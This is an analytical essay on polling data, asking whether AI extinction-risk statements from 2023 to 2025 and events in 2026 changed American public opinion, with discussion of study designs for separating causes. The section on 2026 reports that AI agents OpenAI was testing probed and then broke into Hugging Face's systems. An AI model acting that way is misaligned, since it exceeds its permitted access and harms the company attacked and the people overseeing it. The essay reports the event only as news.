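| Daily worry about AI | 14 April | 2–3 June |
|---|---|---|
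| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little | 45% | 44% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| A lot or more | 7% | 8% |

The share of people who worried little or not at all fell from 72% to 68%. The margin of error on this change would be about 2.6 points for simple random samples, but these samples consisted of volunteers, and the adjustment adds uncertainty.

Rethink Priorities also compared the full range of answers by estimating the chance that a randomly chosen June respondent worries more than a randomly chosen April respondent, counting a tie as half. The estimate was 52%, compared with the 50% expected if nothing had changed. On the rounded figures in the table, the June respondent worries more in about 37% of pairs and less in about 32%, and the rest are ties. Rethink Priorities concluded that any difference was small and that there might be none.

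The CAIS statement may not have caused even this small rise, because Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google and Sam Altman's Senate testimony also fell between the two polls. But daily worry is an imprecise measure of fear of extinction, so the polls could also have missed an effect. Elsey and Moss found that people's worry in April depended more on whether they expected AI to be harmful overall than on whether they expected it to cause extinction. The statement could have persuaded some people that extinction was possible without making them worry about it daily.

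Both polls asked how likely extinction was, but Rethink Priorities changed the scale. In April respondents chose from a list of labels, and 66% chose "not at all likely". In June they gave a percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and an estimated 13% would give exactly zero. The gap between 66% and 13% could come from the change in scale rather than a change in opinion, because someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably choose "not at all likely" from a list and type "1" into a box. The most common answer in June was 1%. The median was 15%, and a minority who gave very high numbers raised the average to 26%. The June question also covered a longer period than either of the April questions.

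### Agreeing with the statement

In the June poll, Rethink Priorities showed people the CAIS statement and estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

The Rethink Priorities survey is evidence that the public agreed with the statement, but not that the statement changed public opinion. Respondents read the sentence in the survey itself, so they could agree with it without having heard of it before. To measure the statement's influence, Rethink Priorities would have needed to know how many people agreed with the same sentence in May, before it was published. It could also have compared people who had come across the statement with similar people who had not, though people who follow AI news probably differ in other ways too.

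People could also agree with the statement without fearing AI much. Since 59% agreed with it and 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all, at least 27% of adults did both. Similarly, a person can want governments to work on preventing a pandemic without worrying about one on most days. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies that would make AI as high a priority as nuclear war.

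Age differences are another reason not to treat agreement with the CAIS statement as fear of extinction. In YouGov's second April poll, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned about extinction from AI (60% compared with 30%). But Rethink Priorities estimated that 18- to 24-year-olds were the age group most likely to disagree with the statement. The age bands and samples differ, so the contrast may be partly noise. Some young people may also worry about AI but object to ranking it alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

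Polls on support for a pause are also hard to compare. On 3 April, 69% of Americans told YouGov they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About a week later, YouGov asked a random third of a new sample the same question, and 61% supported a pause. Respondents in the second poll had already answered questions about nuclear war, asteroids and aliens, which may have made AI seem less urgent. The novelty of the letter may also have worn off. Rethink Priorities, whose question mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed with the letter, estimated support at 51% on 14 April. All three polls found more support than opposition, but changes in wording and context could make it look as if support fell rapidly.

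### Polls around the Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute published its own poll three days before the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a reported margin of error of 2.2 points. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 66% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop "superhuman AI".

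Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, including statements that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of "extreme risks". This is a reasonable way to ask about something most people have never considered, but the answers don't show what people thought before reading the description.

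Respondents also rated extinction much like the other risks. Extinction and AI that is impossible to control were each a good reason not to develop superhuman AI according to 66% of respondents, while 65% said the same about replacing human decision-making and about concentrating power in whoever creates the technology. Respondents may have given similar answers to each item because they dislike superhuman AI in general. The answers varied much more with knowledge of AI. Among people who scored highly on a quiz about what AI can currently do, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores.

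The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the poll the institute sponsored as the first large public survey, to its knowledge, of Americans' attitudes to developing such systems. If so, there is no earlier survey to compare it with. Its headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI with the 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer disclosed that the institute is a donor to its publisher.

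Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the poll's result. According to Hardin, he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This figure seems to come from subtracting the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. It therefore counts everyone else as an opponent of a race, including people who had mixed views, weren't sure, or would develop it through normal business processes. Bryson Gillette classed that last group, together with the 5%, as "bought in" to superhuman AI, and they made up 16% of adults.

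The Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll was better timed. YouGov interviewed 1,770 American adults from 23 to 27 October, starting the day after the statement came out. Android Central (2025) reported that most respondents thought AI would surpass human abilities and might destroy humanity one day.

That majority can't be compared with the 43% in YouGov's June poll, because thinking that AI might one day destroy humanity is different from being concerned about it. The context also differed, because respondents had already answered at least ten questions about AI before the one about destroying humanity. These included whether they had mistaken AI content for something real and whether they could fall in love with a chatbot, and they could have made respondents more suspicious of AI or more relaxed about it.

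The two polls can't show whether opinion changed after the Superintelligence Statement. The Bryson Gillette interviews finished before it and the Yahoo/YouGov interviews began after it, but their questions are too different to compare. A pollster could still repeat the Bryson Gillette questions and use the original poll as a baseline, but the new answers would now also reflect a year of other news about AI.

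## Can their effect be separated from the attention ChatGPT brought?

The pause letter's effect can't be separated from the attention ChatGPT brought. The letter reached the press 15 days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and that spring's polls were too far apart in time to distinguish the effects of the two events. The CAIS statement is an easier case, because most Americans already told pollsters that AI threatened humanity before the statement came out, and the best-timed pair of polls before and after its release shows at most a small rise in worry. Better research designs exist, but none of the researchers discussed below used one to test a statement.

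### Six crowded months

The CAIS statement came out exactly six months after ChatGPT.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6–7 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot Bard, and Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine Bing |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases its chatbot Claude |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to users in the US and UK |
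| 29 March | The pause letter reaches the press |
| 31 March | Italy's data protection regulator blocks ChatGPT |
| 1 May | Newspapers report that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies to the US Senate |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the CAIS statement |

GDN Online described the competition between companies such as Microsoft and Google that May as an "AI arms race" that ChatGPT had started. Governments were also beginning to hold meetings about AI.

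The pause letter's effect is harder to isolate than the CAIS statement's, because three chatbots were released in the two weeks before the letter and a national ban followed two days after it. The CAIS statement was a little further from such events, but Hinton had been warning about AI in interviews for a month before he signed it. Even a researcher who removed the effect of every chatbot would still have to separate the statement's effect from that of his interviews.

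### The statements were partly products of the surge

The signatories of the pause letter asked for a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4, so nobody could have made the request in that form much before GPT-4's release on 14 March. GPT-4 could therefore have changed public opinion directly, through people using it or reading about it, and indirectly, through people reading about the letter it prompted.

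The letter's effect should be measured against a spring with GPT-4 but no letter, rather than a spring with neither. Without the letter, many of the signatories would probably still have given worried interviews, so its own contribution may be a good deal smaller than that of expert warnings in general.

The press release also used existing public worry about AI to promote the CAIS statement. Its figure of 61% of Americans who saw a threat to humanity's future came from a poll that Ipsos conducted for Reuters from 9 to 15 May, before the statement could have affected opinion. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* reports that another 22% disagreed. Reuters's account of the poll, in Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023), credited the spread of ChatGPT with bringing AI to the front of public debate.

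Organisers also choose when to publish. Suppose new chatbots are raising concern by two points a month, and a campaign group releases a letter because people are paying attention. Polls taken a month before and a month after the release will show a rise of four points, even if the letter did nothing. If the group instead publishes at the peak of attention, concern would have faded without the letter, so unchanged poll results could hide a real effect.

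### Interrupted time series

The standard way to correct for an existing trend is an interrupted time series. The researcher takes a long run of readings with a known event in the middle, and fits this equation:

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − T)·Dₜ + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the share of people concerned in week t, and the release comes in week T. The level at the start is a, and b is the weekly trend before the release. Dₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from week T onwards, so c is the jump at the release and d is the change in the trend afterwards. The noise is eₜ. The counterfactual is the old trend continued, a + b·t.

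For example, suppose concern starts at 40% and rises by half a point a week until week 10, when a letter comes out and concern jumps by three points. After that, it rises by only 0.2 points a week. In week 10 the old trend would have given 45%, but the poll shows 48%. By week 20 the old trend would have reached 50%, and the poll also shows 50%, because the slower growth has cancelled the jump. The letter's effect therefore lasted ten weeks. With only two polls, in weeks 9 and 20, researchers would have seen a rise of 5.5 points but not the jump or the slowdown.

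The model works if nothing else happened in week T. To allow for GPT-4, a researcher can add a term g·Lₜ, where Lₜ switches from 0 to 1 on 14 March and g is the jump that the launch caused. But suppose the polls took place on 10 March, 10 April and 10 May. Both switches are at 0 in the first poll and at 1 in the other two, so the researcher can estimate only the sum c + g. If the sum is six points, the letter could have caused all six or none of them. It could also have caused ten, if GPT-4 impressed people enough to lower concern by four. Interviewing a million people in each poll wouldn't help, because the researcher would still lack a poll taken between 14 and 29 March.

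AI Impacts lists two American polls from that gap. In Public First's poll, dated 19 March, 33% wanted to slow AI development and 11% wanted to accelerate it. In Data for Progress's poll, dated 24 March, 56% agreed with a message in favour of slowing down. A single poll can't show whether opinion changed, and the list includes no repeat of either question that spring. Public First also asked for the risk of extinction from AI within a hundred years. The median answer was 1%, but respondents had only six options, so this isn't comparable with the 15% median in Rethink Priorities' June poll.

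More frequent polls help, but only to a limited extent. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a survey that has asked 11 Americans a day since 18 April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. Jones used segmented regression, a method related to interrupted time series analysis, to estimate the date when the trend changed. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year on a seven-point scale until 18 April 2025, and then fell by about 0.98 points a year.

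The standard error on that date is 19 days, so the turning point could plausibly lie anywhere between mid-March and late May 2025. None of the four statements came out in that period. A window that wide around 29 March 2023 would run from 20 February to 5 May and include GPT-4, Claude, the public release of Bard, the pause letter, the Italian ban and Hinton's departure. A researcher who already knows the release date has an easier task than Jones, who had to search for a turning point, but would still need far more than 11 people a day.

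Jones had also run a weekly survey on support for AI from 2020 to April 2022. His two surveys therefore don't cover ChatGPT's launch or any of 2023.

### Attitudes since before ChatGPT

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare. A few surveys asked the same questions before ChatGPT or soon after its launch, and again in 2023. In most of them, attitudes toward AI became more negative.

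In the best-known polling series, the Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

The Monmouth University Poll (2023) is closer to the subject of the statements, because it asked how worried people were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, repeating a question from April 2015. The Sentience Institute, a US think tank, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) compare its 2021 and 2023 answers on whether AI may be harmful. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman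 and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022, and a similar number in summer 2023, on whether they would accept AI in seven kinds of decision.

| Answer | First reading | Second reading | Main events in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence (US) | 44%, April 2015 | 55%, January 2023 | ChatGPT |
| AI may harm future generations (US) | 69.2%, late 2021 | 74.7%, from April 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, pause letter, possibly CAIS statement |
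| AI may harm me personally (US) | 50.7%, late 2021 | 58.7%, from April 2023 | The same |
| More concerned than excited about AI (US) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | GPT-4 and both statements |
| AI is "not acceptable at all" (Switzerland) | 23%, early 2022 | 30%, summer 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both statements |

Baumann and colleagues label their two waves as before and after the "generative AI boom", but the waves also fall before and after the extinction statements. They show that AI's share of Swiss news roughly tripled, which is equally consistent with either explanation. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) are more careful in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. They suggest that both the technology and media coverage of its risks may have contributed to the changes they found, and they warn against reading much into two waves. Only nine of their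 93 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, including one in perceived threat.

In the AIMS survey, fear of personal harm rose by 8 points and fear of harm to future generations by 5.5. This may suggest that people were reacting more to ChatGPT than to extinction warnings, which should arguably raise fear for future generations more than a chatbot that can write reports would. But with about 1,200 people in each wave, the difference between the two rises could easily be noise, and personal fear also had more room to grow.

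Monmouth's January poll is the most useful of these polls because it came before GPT-4 and both statements. Worry that AI threatens human existence had already risen by 11 points since 2015. The margin of error on that change is about eight points if Monmouth's 2015 sample needed similar weighting, so the rise is probably real but could be quite small. None of the four statements can have caused it. It isn't clear that ChatGPT did either, since the two polls are almost eight years apart.

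Answers to other questions had hardly changed. In 2015, 42% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 41% in January 2023, when 60% had heard of products like ChatGPT. Pew's 14-point rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. The questions differ, but together the results suggest that general opinion of AI worsened some time after ChatGPT's first two months.

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that interest in AI grew dramatically after ChatGPT's launch without a significant shift in overall sentiment, which is evidence against crediting the launch with the whole change in public opinion. However, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an analysis in which newspaper headlines became more numerous and more negative after ChatGPT. A delayed reaction to ChatGPT also remains possible, because Twitter users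 are not a representative sample of the public and a new product takes time to reach people who don't follow technology. GPT-4 and the extinction-risk warnings are other possible causes.

### How much of the rise came before the CAIS statement?

Most of the public's concern probably predated the extinction-risk statement of 30 May 2023. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 15 May, 61% already thought AI could put humanity's future at risk. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,819 adults from 18 to 22 May and found that 54% expected AI to endanger humanity and 31% expected it to help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. Concern about extinction in YouGov's American series was no higher in November than in April, and Rethink Priorities found at most a small rise in daily worry between mid-April and early June.

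Neither May poll can show how much opinion was left for the statement to change, because that would require asking the same question again in June. Quinnipiac had an excellent baseline from a week before the release but doesn't seem to have used it. The only attitude question in the trend file of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that goes back to May 2023 is whether workers fear that AI will make their own jobs obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned went from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025.

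The AIMS survey is less useful here because its dates are unclear. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis date the 2023 interviews to April and May, which would put nearly all of them before the CAIS statement, but the Sentience Institute elsewhere gives April to June. Either way, the interviews began after the pause letter, so they can't separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's.

Answers to a few poll questions repeated that spring changed little from before the pause letter to after it. In AI Impacts' list, 64% of Americans in an Ipsos survey published on 9 March said the government should act to prevent job losses from AI, and 63% said so in late April. From January to late May, the share who thought AI text generation was good for society rose from 13% to 19%, and the share who thought it was bad fell from 36% to 34%. These questions have little to do with extinction, but the answers are evidence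 against a sudden general turn against AI.

Pew's series is the main reason for doubt. Pew took no readings between December and August, so all 14 points could have come in June and July. That would be surprising given how worried Americans already were in the May polls, but Pew's data alone can't rule it out.

### Designs that could separate the causes

Daily polling with enough respondents could separate the effects of two events a fortnight apart. It is too late to do this for 2023, but Jones's survey was running when the Superintelligence Statement came out in October 2025. He publishes the individual answers, so anyone can check whether they shifted suddenly after the statement.

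The statements would need a large effect to show up in Jones's survey. It reaches 330 people in 30 days, and the spread of answers implied by his comparison of men and women gives a margin of error of about a quarter of a point on the change from one month to the next. Support was falling by that much every three months. Searching the written explanations that most respondents gave might be more productive. Jones searched them for mentions of water and electricity, which rose steeply over time, and somebody could count mentions of extinction before and after 22 October in the same way.

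A second design uses an ordinary survey that happened to be in the field when a statement came out, and compares people interviewed in the few days before the release with those interviewed in the few days after. ChatGPT had been out for months, so both groups had lived with it for about the same time. This design would suit the CAIS statement, since Altman's testimony was already two weeks old. People who answer a survey late may differ from those who answer at once, for instance because they are busier. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison with a question the statement shouldn't affect, such as worry about climate change. If those answers also change, the two groups were different to begin with.

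*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) may already contain data that could separate the two effects. It reports a survey of 1,099 Americans, conducted from May to July 2023, that repeated YouGov's questions on extinction and a pause. Concern and support for a pause were both slightly higher than in YouGov's April poll, but the samples differed, so this isn't good evidence of a rise. If enough of the interviews took place before the 30 May statement, comparing responses from before and after it would give much better evidence. However, the Sentience Institute elsewhere dates the same survey to June and July, in which case all the interviews took place after the statement.

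A researcher could also compare people who had heard of a statement with people who had not, provided the two groups were otherwise similar. In the Monmouth University Poll, for example, a difference in age could have hidden an effect of news about AI. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried about human existence as those who had heard little or nothing, but they were also disproportionately young, and the young were less worried (46% of those under 35, against 61% of those aged 55 and over). Among people of the same age, those who had heard more may well have been more worried. It would be better still to interview the same people before and after a statement's release, because each person's earlier answer would be the baseline.

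The last option is to compare countries. ChatGPT reached much of the world at once, but newspaper coverage of the statements varied by country. If concern rose by seven points in a country where the CAIS statement led the news, and by four where hardly anyone reported it, the estimate of the statement's effect would be three points. This assumes that concern would otherwise have risen equally in both, which is doubtful if people in the first country also used chatbots more. Switzerland might offer a fairer comparison, since its German, French and Italian speakers live under one government but read different newspapers. Baumann and colleagues found that the gaps in AI acceptance between language regions had widened by 2023. They did not measure how much each region's press wrote about the statements, and even if they had, the 17 months between their survey waves would make it hard to attribute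 the change to the statements.

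## Did opinion move more in 2026, when warnings came with real incidents?

Fear of extinction from AI rose more among American liberals in 2026 than any change polls found after the 2023 statements, but it did not rise among conservatives. YouGov's mid-September article *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned that AI would end humanity, up from 42% in 2023. The share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

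In early April 2026, Americans overall were no more concerned about AI than they had been three years earlier, so some of the rise in concern among liberals probably came between April and September. During those months, AI agents broke into a company's computers and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The polls can't show how much each event contributed to the rise.

### From the break-in to Amodei's essay

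In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, for example by running commands on a computer. *Pacing the Frontier* came out about a week later, on 28 July.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Other current and former Anthropic employees gave similar warnings, according to the conservative outlet Blaze News. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for slower development of the most capable models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown, while President Trump dismissed the warnings.

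The break-in was still in the news that week. On 16 September The Express Tribune, which published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), also ran a story about OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. Someone who answered a poll in mid-September could easily have read about the warnings and the break-in on the same day.

### Before the incidents

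The best baseline is YouGov's *AI* (2026), which polled 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April and found that 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov has asked the same question since 2023, and the figure was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in June 2025. If the two most recent samples had similar weighting, the margin of error on the two-point rise since June 2025 is about 5.4 points, so concern may not have risen.

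The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 also came out between these two readings, so they are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for it. They are evidence against a large and lasting effect on fear of extinction, but they are nine months apart and could easily have missed a rise that faded by the end of the year. Other worries barely changed. The share "very concerned" about deepfakes was 63% both times, and the share very concerned about dependency on technology went from 50% to 49%.

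YouGov had also asked a broader question a few weeks earlier. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The figure appears to come from YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adults between 18 February and 1 March. The question didn't name AI, so the 41% should not be treated as the starting point for a rise to 45%.

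The last poll before the break-in appears in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Between 29 May and 3 June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Few of them ranked AI among their top issues.

Before the September warnings, more Americans were already pessimistic about AI than optimistic, though fewer than half were concerned about extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive one.

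### What the September polls found

YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives is the only September result on extinction with a clear baseline. If liberals are a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their mind, a 19-point rise among liberals would raise the national figure by about five points to around 50%, a little above any earlier reading in the series. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on what moderates thought.

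Part of the liberal rise may have come before April. YouGov's April tables break the answers down by party and 2024 vote but not by ideology. Among both Democrats and Kamala Harris voters, 52% were concerned. If liberals were also at about 52%, about ten of the 19 points came before the break-in and any of the September warnings.

The possible causes also depend on the dates of the later interviews. If YouGov finished them before 8 September, neither Coxon nor Amodei can have contributed, and the break-in and *Pacing the Frontier* become more likely causes. If it interviewed people after 12 September, all four could have contributed. An article published in mid-September fits either case.

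The most widely reported September figure comes from a Politico poll, for which the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune reported that 17% thought advanced AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. The headline figure of 63% combines all three groups. "Moderate" is an easy answer for someone without a firm view, and the total without it is 37%.

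Three other American polls followed:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.
- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for the Economist from 18 to 21 September. The risks of AI were "very serious" according to 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.
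- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

The table shows which of the main 2026 results have an earlier reading of the same question.

| Interviews in 2026 | Result | Earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March–2 April (YouGov) | 45% concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% in April 2023, 43% in June 2025 |
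| 29 May–3 June (Jain) | 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely | None known |
| Published mid-September (YouGov) | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% and 45% in 2023 |
| 13–15 September (Politico) | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | None known |
| 16–18 September (CBS News) | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | None known |
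| Released 30 September (Quinnipiac) | 73% concerned about a threat to human survival | None known |
| Released 30 September (Quinnipiac) | 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | Little changed since March |

The middle column's 45%, 63% and 73% can't be read as a rise because, as with the 2023 polls, the questions differ too much. For example, "could potentially threaten human survival" is much easier to agree with than "will cause the end of the human race". Public First and Quinnipiac also asked about AI's threat to humanity in spring 2023, but in a different form.

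In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its findings as a response to that week's warnings. Its headline refers to AI's impact in general, which may include jobs and schools as well as extinction. On 10 September, YouGov's *The possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026) also asked Britons directly whether that was a realistic prospect. This was two days after Coxon's resignation and two days before Amodei's essay, so asking the same question a week later would have been a decent test of the essay's effect.

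### Pausing, slowing and stopping

In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. In 2023 polls about the pause letter, between 51% and 69% had supported a pause. The Politico question was worded differently and mentioned the benefits of advanced AI, so the lower figure isn't evidence that support fell, but there is no clear sign of a surge either.

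Amodei had called for slower development, but the Politico poll didn't offer that as an answer. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many of the 48% who chose a pause in the Politico poll might therefore have preferred a slowdown.

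### Warnings or incidents?

Quinnipiac asked Americans about AI's effect on their daily lives before the summer and again after the break-in and the warnings. Americans had already turned against AI by March, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number expected it to do more harm than good in their lives. Six months later, the answers had hardly changed.

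If liberals' fear of extinction was rising during those months while general opinion of AI was steady, the cause was probably something specific to extinction or loss of control, as both the warnings and the break-in were. This inference is weak because it combines two pollsters' results and compares liberals with the whole country. YouGov's headline about concerns "rising quickly" also suggests that general opinion was not steady, although people can come to see AI's risks as more serious without expecting more harm in their own lives.

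A Quinnipiac poll gives a little evidence that the break-in was not the main cause of the fear. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. If news about runaway agents had caused most of the fear, more people might have chosen the agents. But that share could have risen from, say, 15% in June, and some people may have blamed the break-in on careless humans at OpenAI.

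The case for the warnings depends partly on whether people believed the executives who gave them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction sincerely believed it, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These answers are compatible, because a person can believe that Amodei is worried and still not trust him, or anyone else in his position, to build the technology safely, and that distrust may make the warning more frightening.

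It may not be possible to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the incidents. Suppose the break-in alone would have raised concern by two points and the warnings alone by one, but together they raised it by eight, because the break-in made the warnings believable and the warnings explained why the break-in mattered. Removing the warnings would then reduce the increase by six points, and removing the break-in would reduce it by seven. Those effects add up to 13 points, so the eight-point increase can't be divided between the two causes. This could have happened in 2026, and it would also explain why warnings alone had achieved so little in 2023.

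### Stronger models and fear for jobs

People might also have become more afraid by using AI models, which had improved a great deal since 2023, but the April YouGov poll gives some reason to doubt this. Only 34% of Americans thought AI was better than professionals at creating software, and 37% thought it would be better in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. Most people had apparently not concluded from using AI that it was overtaking experts or soon would.

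Stronger models could still have raised fear indirectly, by helping to cause both the incidents and the warnings. Weaker agents could not have broken into Hugging Face, and without rapid progress Amodei would have had less reason to ask for a slowdown. In that sense, stronger models are not a competing explanation.

Fear for jobs rose, but much of the rise came too early for the break-in to have caused it. In the trend file of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. McClain and Park also describe growing worry about jobs in a survey from June, before the break-in. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years before. A CBS News (2026) poll in May found that most younger and older Americans expected AI to reduce jobs.

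Concern about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 45% in April 2026, roughly the same period in which Quinnipiac's job figure rose, so fear for jobs may have contributed. Fear for jobs would explain a change over the summer less well, unless it jumped again after June. CBS News found in September that pessimism about AI was connected to fears about jobs. That could mean that job fears make people pessimistic about AI, or that pessimists give gloomy answers to both questions.

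### Why would only liberals become more afraid?

If concern rose by different amounts among liberals and conservatives, one group must have heard more of the expert warnings, believed them more, or also responded to something else.

Differences in exposure alone are unlikely to explain why concern rose among liberals but not conservatives. If conservatives had been half as likely as liberals to hear the warnings but had reacted in the same way, their concern should have risen by nine or ten points, half the liberal rise. Instead, it fell by one point. Exposure alone could explain this only if conservatives had missed the story almost entirely, which is implausible because the president most of them voted for was publicly dismissing the warnings.

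Party politics fits better. People often take cues on unfamiliar issues from politicians they trust. In September, Blaze News pointed out that Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, had proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, while Trump had rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the AI race. Trump's position may have cancelled out the warnings' effect on conservatives, or the warnings may never have affected them.

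Which party holds the presidency may also affect concern. Conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals in 2023, under a Democratic president, but much less concerned than liberals in 2026, under a Republican one. Voters may worry more about a dangerous technology when they distrust the government that would have to control it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats were only four points more concerned than Republicans in April 2026, when Trump had been in office for more than a year.

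Democrats had also become more worried about AI's effect on the environment. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about it, up from about half in 2025. Neither Coxon's warning nor the break-in is an obvious reason for this rise, which is similar in size to the rise in liberals' fear of extinction. This suggests that many people on the left were turning against AI as a whole.

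There is less agreement on how wide the divide is.

| 2026 question | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race (February–March) | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (April) | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans | 4 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (published mid-September) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
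| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (13–15 September) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" (18–21 September) | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

The September gaps are wider than the one in April, but the April gap has a margin of error of about ten points either way, because each party had only 300 to 400 respondents. Comparing liberals with conservatives also tends to produce larger gaps than comparing Democrats with Republicans, since both parties include moderates. So the divide likely grew over the summer, but probably by less than the change from four points to 17 suggests.

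Blaze News reported that 17% of both Harris voters and Trump voters in the September Politico poll thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Most of the partisan gap in perceived risk came from the next answer, a "significant" risk, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. The gap was somewhat larger on policy, where 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. CBS News, by contrast, found that opinions on AI did not closely follow party lines.

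Before the summer, the psychology research group Clearer Thinking had found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. Even with other personal characteristics included, its statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Politicians had not clearly divided by party either. In the week of the Politico poll, Sanders headlined a Washington forum on AI with Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who had signed the Superintelligence Statement.

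Liberals and conservatives also use AI differently. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (March 2026) found that people who called themselves very liberal were more likely than those who called themselves very conservative to have tried AI (71% vs. 61%), but less likely to use it regularly (18% vs. 28%). Regular use might make AI seem less threatening, or people who dislike AI might avoid it. Either way, the pattern existed before the break-in, so it can explain why liberals were more receptive to bad news about AI, but not the timing of that news.

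### Did the rise last?

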